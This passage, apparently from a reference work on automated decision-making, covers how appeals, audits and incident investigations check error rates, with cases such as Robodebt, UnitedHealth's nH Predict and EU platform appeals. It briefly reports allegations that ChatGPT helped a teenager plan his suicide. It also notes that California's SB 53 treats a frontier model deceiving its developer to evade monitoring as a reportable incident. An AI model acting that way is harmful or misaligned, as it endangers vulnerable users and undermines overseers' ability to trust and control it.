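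Critics object that under the test, what an individual may contest depends on averages. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in 1976 that it treats procedure as a way to prevent errors at reasonable cost and neglects other values, such as dignity and equality. The majority relied on an average in Eldridge's own case, reasoning that disability recipients generally need the money less than people on welfare do. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

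In the court's defence, nobody can tell which cases are exceptions before looking at them, so rules about who gets a hearing have to rely on general facts. Eldridge could also have had a full hearing later, with new evidence and a fresh decision. The average affected only when he could contest the decision, though the delay was serious because the process took more than a year. The criticism is much stronger if an agency cites its accuracy to justify having no proper appeal at all. Without any appeals or checks, the agency wouldn't know how accurate it was.

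### Rules that require an individual decision

Some rules prevent organisations from relying on averages alone. Many members of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage. Federal rules require these plans to base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on each patient's circumstances. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare clarified that plans may use algorithms to assist with these decisions. But according to AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*, an algorithm breaks the rules if it decides "based on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history".

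The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that, under the guidance, software may predict how long a rehabilitation patient will stay, but an insurer can't end coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. Someone has to assess the patient's condition first. This requirement is close to the right to be an exception that Cen and Raghavan propose, although it applies to every patient, not only those who object.

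In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR, the main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make such decisions only in certain situations, such as when a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. People can generally give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

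An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it hadn't decided anything, while the bank couldn't explain the score.

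In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the credit company had used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers. Under a rule like this, Houston's teachers would at least have had someone independent look at the calculation.

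The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding whether people qualify for public benefits. Unlike Article 22, it can apply when a human makes the final decision. It doesn't give people a right to have the decision changed. Researchers at AlgoSoc think it may add little to the GDPR now that the court reads Article 22 so broadly.

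The start date of Article 86 is open to dispute. The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as benefits and credit until 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The postponed parts listed in the EU AI Act's *Article 113* don't include Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But they do include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an organisation might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The right probably applies already, since lawmakers could easily have added Article 86 to the list.

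### How little a reversal rate can show

When outsiders can't see how often a system is wrong, they often use the reversal rate instead. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 20 patients appeal and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 refusals, so the overall error rate is still unknown.

If every appeal was decided correctly, at least 18 refusals were wrong and at least two were right. With N refusals, A appeals and R reversals, the share of wrong refusals lies between

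R / N and (N − A + R) / N.

That is between 0.18% and 99.98%. Where the true figure falls depends on who appeals:

| Wrong refusals among the 10,000 | Wrongly refused patients who appealed | Rightly refused patients who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100% | 0.02% |
| 800 | 2.25% | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 9,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 9,998 | 0.18% | 100% |

The first and last rows are barely credible, because every patient in one of the groups would have had to appeal. The others are harder to rule out. If 8% of refusals were wrong, as at Ana's agency, wrongly refused patients would have to be about 100 times as likely to appeal as the rest. If 90% were wrong, both groups would have to be equally likely to appeal. Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which suggests a figure below 90%, but many patients are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Only a random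 review of the refusals that nobody appealed can narrow the range much.

Reversal rates also depend on which cases are counted. In *Mathews*, the parties cited rates of 58.6% and 3.3% for the same system. The higher figure covered only people who had appealed beyond the first internal review. Of all denials, 12.2% were reversed at some stage, or 3.3% if reversals at the first review are left out. The court gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence. Winning an appeal with a new medical report doesn't show that the original decision was unreasonable.

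### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

These numbers match the best-known allegation about an AI system in US health insurance. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall at home, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

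His estate and other plaintiffs sued in 2023. They allege that the company relied on nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. These proportions are the same as in the example above, so on their own they are consistent with almost any share of wrong denials.

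Figures for Medicare Advantage plans as a whole are more informative because more people appealed. In 2023 the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans reversed at least 9.6% of all denials, or about 307,000. Some of these denials may have been reasonable given the paperwork the insurer had at the time, but the patients still had to appeal to get care that their plan would cover.

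Another allegation is that company managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict predicted, or about five hours for a 20-day prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes this to the news site STAT. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for individual assessment. If it applied to the average of an employee's cases, the employee would have to offset a longer stay for one patient with a shorter stay for another. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool only as a guide.

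The lawsuit no longer depends much on the error rate. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs continue with breach of contract and a related claim about good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). Chipman and Graham (2026) point out in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents that promised decisions by clinicians. If software made the decisions, UnitedHealth could have broken that promise even if nH Predict was usually right.

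In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories (Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The company then sought to add a defence based on the legal status of its approved rates. The plaintiffs objected that it had missed the deadline by more than a year (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth filed an amended answer in September.

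No court has yet decided whether the company did anything wrong. Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made errors because it averaged people's incomes. Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their payment depended on that fortnight's income. From 2015, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply old payslips or bank statements, the system typically spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

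Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so averaging gave her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights:

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
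| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

If every dollar above A$150 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, she would appear to owe A$425 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 in all. Her annual income total was right, but the figure for every fortnight was wrong. Many people claim benefits because their income has fallen or is irregular, so averaging was least reliable for the people it targeted.

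People who appealed could win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year, and other members of the tribunal also set debts aside. But decisions at this level were unpublished and didn't bind the government in other cases. The government could have appealed to a higher level, where a loss would have been public. Instead it accepted the losses and kept sending debt notices.

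Going to court could end the same way. After Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the immediate dispute. In November 2019, shortly after it stopped relying on averaging alone, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that her averaged debt wasn't valid. When a Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

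In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. Carney's rulings should have prompted the government to get a definitive legal answer and recheck every averaged debt, because his reasoning applied to far more people than the five whose cases he decided. The commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions at this level when they raise important points of law or policy, so that other claimants and their lawyers could use them.

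## Audits: checking the target and the cases behind it

Appeals cover only the decisions that people challenge. Ana's agency refused 9,999 other people in the same year, and most of them probably never appealed. To find out how many of those refusals were wrong, or whether the agency still meets its 1% target, someone has to check decisions that nobody challenged.

### Re-deciding a random sample

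An auditor first has to decide what counts as an error. The refusal of Ana's claim is an error if the auditor checks what claimants really earned, but not if the auditor only checks whether each decision was reasonable given the file. An agency that publishes an error rate should state which definition it used.

The auditor then draws claims at random from all the year's decisions, and caseworkers decide them again without seeing the model's answers. One caseworker per claim isn't enough. Suppose caseworkers are right 95% of the time, and the model got eight of 1,000 sampled claims wrong. A caseworker would disagree with the model on about 57 claims, and would be wrong on about 50 of those. Counting every disagreement as a model error would give an error rate of 5.7% instead of 0.8%. If a second caseworker decided those 57 claims independently, both caseworkers would disagree with the model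 on only about ten, which a senior official could then examine closely.

Some disagreements have no clear answer. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the VA acknowledged that equally competent staff could often reach different decisions on the same evidence. An auditor can report such cases separately.

The sample is also too small to show that the agency met its target. With eight errors in 1,000 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%. If the measured rate stayed at 0.8%, the agency would have to review roughly 5,000 claims to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

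By the rule of three, an auditor who finds no errors in n cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that has driven many miles without a death. For 300 cases, the limit is 1%. Ana's agency meets its target with a true error rate of 0.8%, but it has only a 9% chance of passing a test that requires no errors in 300 claims.

### Ana's group within the sample

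A clean result overall is much weaker evidence about any one group. If 50 of the 300 claimants came from Ana's district, finding no errors among them would show only that the district's error rate was probably below 6%. Hotel workers are even harder to check this way. They make up about 3% of claimants, so a sample of 300 would include about ten, of whom only one or two would have been refused. The audit could easily miss that 30% of refused hotel workers were entitled to the benefit.

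The agency can solve this by sampling each group separately:

| Group | Decisions in the year | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel workers refused | 500 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Other refusals | 9,500 | 400 | 27 | 6.75% |
| Grants | 90,000 | 400 | 0 | 0% |

To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each group by its share of all decisions:

0.005 × 30% + 0.095 × 6.75% + 0.9 × 0% ≈ 0.79%.

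Dividing the 87 errors by the 1,000 claims reviewed gives 8.7%, which overstates the overall error rate because the auditor deliberately looked where errors were common. But this design leaves the error rate among grants uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 400 grants still allows a rate of up to 0.75%, which would mean 675 wrong payments.

### Counting harm as well as errors

Under a target of "at most 1% wrong", a wrong refusal that delays a payment by a week counts the same as one that causes someone to lose their home. An auditor can instead estimate the harm from each error and average it over all decisions.

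Suppose two models each make eight errors in 1,000 decisions. The first model's errors cost claimants $50 each, so the average harm is 40 cents per decision. Seven of the second model's errors also cost $50 each, but the eighth leads to an eviction that the agency values at $20,000. Its average harm is $20.35 per decision, about 50 times as high, although the error rates are identical.

Random samples often miss such errors because the errors are rare. If one decision in 10,000 leads to an eviction, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. It is therefore safer to set a separate limit for the most serious errors and to look for them where they are likely, for example among refused claimants who were already behind on their rent.

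### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit with a sound random sample can still mislead if the organisation being audited decides what counts as an error. This happened in a quality review programme run by the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans whose claims the VA has refused.

Each year the programme randomly selected at least 5% of the judges' draft decisions. A team of experienced attorneys checked these drafts and wrote to the judge about any legal errors before the decision went out. The Board hoped this would reduce appeals and remands (cases a higher court sends back to be decided again). Because the selection was random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have come from the review.

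In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. They think this was probably by design. The Board also used the programme to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, usually 91% to 95%, and every error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate.

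The reviewers were lenient. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the study's authors, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had called error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

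That doesn't mean three-quarters of all the decisions were wrong, since veterans chose which ones to appeal. A remand also often means the Board explained its decision badly, not that the veteran was entitled to more. And the experiment couldn't detect whether judges wrote every draft more carefully because the reviewers might pick it, since that would have improved reviewed and unreviewed decisions equally. But the Board's accuracy rate is hard to reconcile with the court's view of the same decisions, unless the court was far too strict.

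In 2023, GAO found that reviewers still counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. Judges were free to ignore the feedback, and the Board didn't check whether they had corrected the errors. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts (8.1%) from the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. GAO calculated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions may have contained an error. The range reflects only sampling uncertainty and doesn't account for errors that reviewers left out because they considered them debatable.

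*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, relates this to *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which assumed that individual hearings would make agencies' decisions accurate. Agencies now decide so many cases that hearings alone haven't achieved this, and many scholars look to internal quality control instead. Ames, who used to run the Board's quality review, and his co-authors conclude that neither is enough. They want courts and affected groups to press agencies from outside while managers fix the process from inside. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) extend the argument to civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They think due process should cover how courts ensure accuracy across all their cases, as well as the opportunities available to litigants who can use them.

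### Are individual appeals the wrong focus?

Social media companies make far more decisions than any benefits agency, and software makes most of them. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that enforcing rules on this scale is always probabilistic. A platform that removes more hate speech will also remove more innocent posts, so it has to choose which errors to favor.

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2023) concludes that the most important choices in moderation come before any individual post is reviewed, when a company writes its rules, sets the thresholds for its software and decides where to put its staff. Regulators have instead treated moderators like judges and given users ever more rights to have individual posts reviewed, which Douek calls "accountability theater". Douek recommends that regulators require annual moderation plans, quality assurance and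 audits.

In a reply titled *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick agrees that individual appeals often come too late and do too little, but argues that understanding any system also requires studying individual decisions, because they are an essential part of it. Companies can also use audits and reports for show, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Klonick especially worries about letting a government agency enforce a standard as vague as "quality" on people's speech.

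Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman propose a compromise in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of qualified staff. Griffin and Stallman argue that this doesn't require a person to look at every complaint, and that doing so would mostly produce overworked moderators who approve whatever the software decided. They would rather have a smaller number of well-paid experts study representative samples and correct the software. They still think anyone who loses a whole account should generally be able to talk to a human about it.

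### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has now produced enough appeals to test these arguments. Users complain first to the platform and can then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding. The internal appeals have made a practical difference for many users. In the first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed this way, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

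There is less sign that the platforms learned from their mistakes. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' own reports that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million). If the platforms were learning, this rate might be expected to fall. It rose instead, although changes in who appeals, or in which services report outcomes, could explain the increase.

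The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its appealed decisions and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%, but this doesn't show that YouTube is more accurate. As with the insurer's denials, a reversal rate is weak evidence about the decisions that nobody appealed, and it can change when appealing gets easier. In *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the Commission announced that Meta had promised to make its complaint systems more accessible, which could change Meta's reversal rate even if its moderation stayed the same.

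At the independent bodies, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year went against the platform. Maynard wonders whether these were stronger cases or whether the platforms had been too easy on themselves. A large part of the explanation is probably that the platforms often didn't send the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

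| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Against the platform by default, because it sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Against the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all these decisions, but only 59% of those in which somebody saw the content. Many wins changed nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that at another body, User Rights, TikTok followed the outcome in nearly 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%. That gap is too large to ignore, even though some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and have an interest in more cooperation from platforms.

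People who lost their accounts fared worst. Appeals Centre Europe received the content for fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Griffin and Stallman thought these account decisions deserved the most thorough review.

Some evidence also supports Klonick's point that cases matter. When users complained that a platform had left hate speech online, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 70% of the 1,433 cases it reviewed. It also disagreed with 45% of the 77 removals for hate speech it reviewed. In another case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's nude picture although the nipples were blurred, as the rules require. An overall error rate for nudity would count this as one mistake, but the details of the case give a reason to check whether the software recognises blurring.

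However, users and campaign groups chose which posts to dispute, so 70% isn't the platforms' error rate for hate speech. To find that rate, a platform could draw a random sample of the hate speech reports it rejected and have outside experts decide them. The dispute bodies may also have little time for careful analysis. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that the fees platforms currently pay these bodies reward quantity over quality.

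On this evidence, Douek is right that appeals can't measure or fix a whole system. But appeals show an auditor where to look, and they are often the only way for someone to get an account back.

### OpenAI's averages and the lawsuits

AI developers also publish averages for their own systems, sometimes for errors that could be fatal. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which reports how an updated GPT-5 handled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader rated 91% of its responses as compliant with the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version.

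With that many conversations, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way. But OpenAI picked conversations that were hard for its models, so 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use. The company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, over a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The test doesn't support multiplying that number by 9% to get about 100,000 failures a week.

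OpenAI estimated that non-compliant responses in real conversations had fallen by 65%, but it didn't give the rate itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%. The standard is also open to dispute, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, to its standard tests for new models. A month later, its safety documentation for GPT-5.1 covered both. The company has since replaced the model that scored 91%, so that figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT today.

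Several families have sued OpenAI over individual deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said in court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

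The 91% figure can't settle this case. Raine used GPT-4o, an older model, and died six months before OpenAI published the test. A court can read his actual conversations, and even a figure for GPT-4o would describe other ones. The 100 referrals are also a kind of average. They are relevant to how the chatbot treated him overall, but they wouldn't excuse a later reply that helped him plan his death, if there was one.

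OpenAI's report may help the family argue that a safer design was possible. Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The family would still have to show that such a design was feasible before April 2025.

Averages matter more in the suits that eight state attorneys general brought on 14 October 2026. As Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The dispute is about the product in general, so a court could reasonably ask how often it failed and what the company knew about the failures. The most useful figure would be a failure rate from a random sample of children's real conversations, weighted by severity.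 A high score on test conversations wouldn't be enough, particularly if most of the simulated users were adults.

### Where harmful cases belong in an audit

Adding the case of someone who has been harmed, such as Ana, to the next audit would bias the audit's estimate of the error rate. Suppose an auditor finds eight errors in 1,000 random claims, a rate of 0.8%, then adds 20 complaints, 15 of them justified. The combined rate is 23 in 1,020, or about 2.3%, and it would rise or fall with the number of complaints the auditor chose to include. If Ana's claim comes up in the random draw, it counts like any other, and the agency must keep it in the sample even if an appeal has already corrected the decision.

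The auditor can instead use her case to choose a targeted sample. If the import software dropped her employer's notice, the auditor should check other claims with notices in the same format and report their error rate separately. The auditor can also include these claims in the main estimate by sampling them at random and weighting the result by the size of the group, as with the hotel workers.

A harmful case can also be used to test the system. The agency could write 20 versions of Ana's file with different employers, dates and document formats, establish the right answer for each, and test the model on them before every update. It should withhold some of them from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass those files without fixing the underlying problem.

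A test set built from past failures will be harder than the agency's ordinary work, so the agency shouldn't present a score on it as comparable to the 1% target. The set also gets harder as the agency adds new cases. If one model scores 94% and its successor scores 91% on a longer list, the agency has to run the old model on the new list before it can tell which model is better.

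## Incident investigations: what one serious harm should trigger

An incident investigation begins with one event that did serious harm or nearly did, whereas an audit samples many decisions, most of which harmed nobody. Suppose the agency's import software dropped the notice from Ana's employer, the model refused her claim, and her landlord evicted her before she won her appeal. The agency should investigate even if it met its 1% target that year, because meeting the target doesn't show how the notice disappeared or whether others are disappearing too.

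### Why investigators study single events

Airlines have an excellent safety record, but investigators still examine crashes in detail because a low crash rate can't show whether preventable causes remain. They don't have to prove first that crashes are too frequent. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for air accident investigations, makes prevention their sole objective.

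One event is poor evidence of how often a system fails, but it can be enough to show why it fails, as with the misread foreign pensions. Investigators also study near misses, since the same fault may cause harm next time. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, adds that a public inquiry lets other companies learn from findings the operator might otherwise keep secret.

### From the first day to the finished repair

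Evidence disappears quickly, so the agency should start by copying Ana's file, the dropped notice, the logs and the exact software versions before anyone repairs anything. If the fault is still causing harm, staff can take over the affected claims while technicians make the copies.

Next comes a timeline, which for Ana might look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Ana's job ends |
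| 4 March | Her employer sends the notice, and the import software drops it |
| 23 March | The model refuses her claim, and an official confirms the refusal |
| 30 March | Ana appeals |
| 4 June | Her landlord evicts her |
| 18 June | Her appeal succeeds |

The timeline shows that a faster appeal could also have prevented the eviction. An investigator who looked only at the model would have missed this.

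For each event, investigators then ask what made it possible or more likely. Perhaps a payroll company had changed its file format in January, the import software gave no warning when it failed to read a file, and the official saw a summary with no sign that anything was missing. These are contributing conditions, and removing any one of them might have saved Ana's home.

The agency should test any explanation for the refusal. It can restore the notice and rerun the claim to see whether the claim is then granted. It should also look at cases the software decided correctly. If the software read other notices in the new format correctly, the format can't be the whole explanation.

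A useful recommendation names who should change what, and by when. Changes that work even when people are tired or busy are usually better than reminders. For example, making the software block any refusal until someone has dealt with a failed import would probably work better than telling officials to watch for missing notices.

Finally, someone has to check the repair, preferably with a test the investigators chose before seeing the results. The agency might run 500 old notices in every known format through the new software. It should also keep looking for wrongly refused claimants whose notices were missing, because a notice can get lost in other ways.

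### Finding causes without assigning blame

People are less likely to describe their mistakes if doing so could get them fired. Aviation therefore separates safety inquiries from decisions about punishment and compensation. Under Annex 13, the purpose of an investigation is not to apportion blame or liability. US law bars the NTSB's report from lawsuits for damages, although courts generally admit its investigators' factual findings. Since the 1970s, US pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty.

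Hospitals and airlines also use just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes without excusing all conduct. The engineer and lawyer David Marx set out an influential version for healthcare in 2001. Under his approach, managers console someone who makes a slip, coach someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut, and discipline someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk.

Suppose the official confirmed Ana's refusal after looking at it for ten seconds. A common test is whether a colleague with the same training and workload would have done the same. If most of them also confirm refusals in ten seconds, disciplining this official won't protect the next claimant, and the agency should ask why nobody has more time. One weakness of such schemes, as the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has pointed out, is that somebody has to draw the line between a shortcut and recklessness.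 If managers draw it, they may judge their own staffing decisions more generously than the official's ten-second review.

Any compensation for Ana is a separate matter, but she should receive the investigators' factual findings so she can use them in a claim.

### Root cause analysis and England's hospitals

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industry. In the simplest version, a team keeps asking why something happened until it reaches a cause that explains the rest. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally and colleagues, 2017) criticises the search for a single root cause, because serious events usually have several interacting causes. It also objects that hospitals analyse each event in isolation, often under political pressure, and then choose weak remedies.

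Kellogg and colleagues (2017) found similar problems when they reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one US academic medical centre. Training was the most common proposed solution, and the same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

In August 2022, NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to replace its Serious Incident Framework from 2015. Under the old framework, a hospital had to investigate any event that met the definition of a serious incident, normally within 60 working days. The new one has no such general threshold. Each organisation studies its own incidents and decides in a written plan which ones to investigate fully and which to handle with something shorter, such as a team discussion. Organisations must still fully investigate some events, including deaths probably caused by problems in care.

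A hospital that has already investigated ten similar falls may learn little from an eleventh investigation, and its staff could spend the time preventing falls. But the eleventh patient may then not get a full investigation of their own fall. The framework also tells investigators not to judge whether an incident was preventable or who is liable. That may help staff speak openly, but patients often want to know both, and have to ask through a complaint, an inquest or a claim.

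### Which events a company must report

EU law on medical devices treats unexpected serious harm differently from harm that the manufacturer predicted. Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents individually, except for expected side-effects that they have described in the product information and quantified in the technical documentation. Under Article 88, they must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of these side-effects if it could significantly change the balance of benefits and risks.

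Suppose a manufacturer has documented that an implant causes a certain infection in 1% of patients. Ten infections among 1,000 patients would match that rate, but 25 would suggest that something had changed. A related regulation for laboratory tests makes the same exception for "expected erroneous results", which is very close to what this reference calls expected errors. It's less clear how the exception applies to software that reads scans, since a missed cancer isn't a side-effect in the ordinary sense.

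AI laws have their own triggers:

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Serious incidents, except documented and quantified side-effects | 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
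| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, with no exception for expected errors. A death can be reportable even if the provider had published an error rate that allowed for it. Indirect harm can also count, and the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan. For fundamental rights, the draft limits reporting to significant interference on a large scale, so one wrong benefit refusal probably wouldn't qualify, but a fault that dropped hundreds of notices might. Most providers may not have to report anything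 yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027.

The two state laws have a much narrower purpose. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count before anyone is harmed, if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines critical safety incidents similarly. Neither law would require anyone to report Ana's eviction, so her agency needs its own trigger for an investigation.

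### Error budgets

Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) and a later workbook describe a way software companies tolerate failures without ignoring the serious ones. A team sets a target, such as having its service work 99.9% of the time, and treats the remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes over 30 days, as a budget for failures. The team can keep releasing new features while budget remains. If it runs out, the team stops most releases until the service is reliable again.

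The workbook's sample policy also requires a review if a single incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, even if the service is still within its target. *Site Reliability Engineering* lists common triggers that don't depend on the budget, such as any loss of users' data. Google calls these reviews blameless postmortems, and they follow the same principle as aviation safety inquiries.

Ana's agency has a budget of 1,000 errors a year, or about 77 in four weeks, and typically makes 62. If dropped notices caused 16 wrong refusals in four weeks, they would use more than 20% of the four-week budget and trigger a review. But Ana's eviction counts as only one error, so the agency also needs to review every wrong refusal that causes someone to lose their home.

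### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. US drivers must generally wait in that situation.

The federal inquiry began with this one event. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency learned of it from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA concluded from this mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before, though a company might cite the same mileage to show that one violation is a rare exception.

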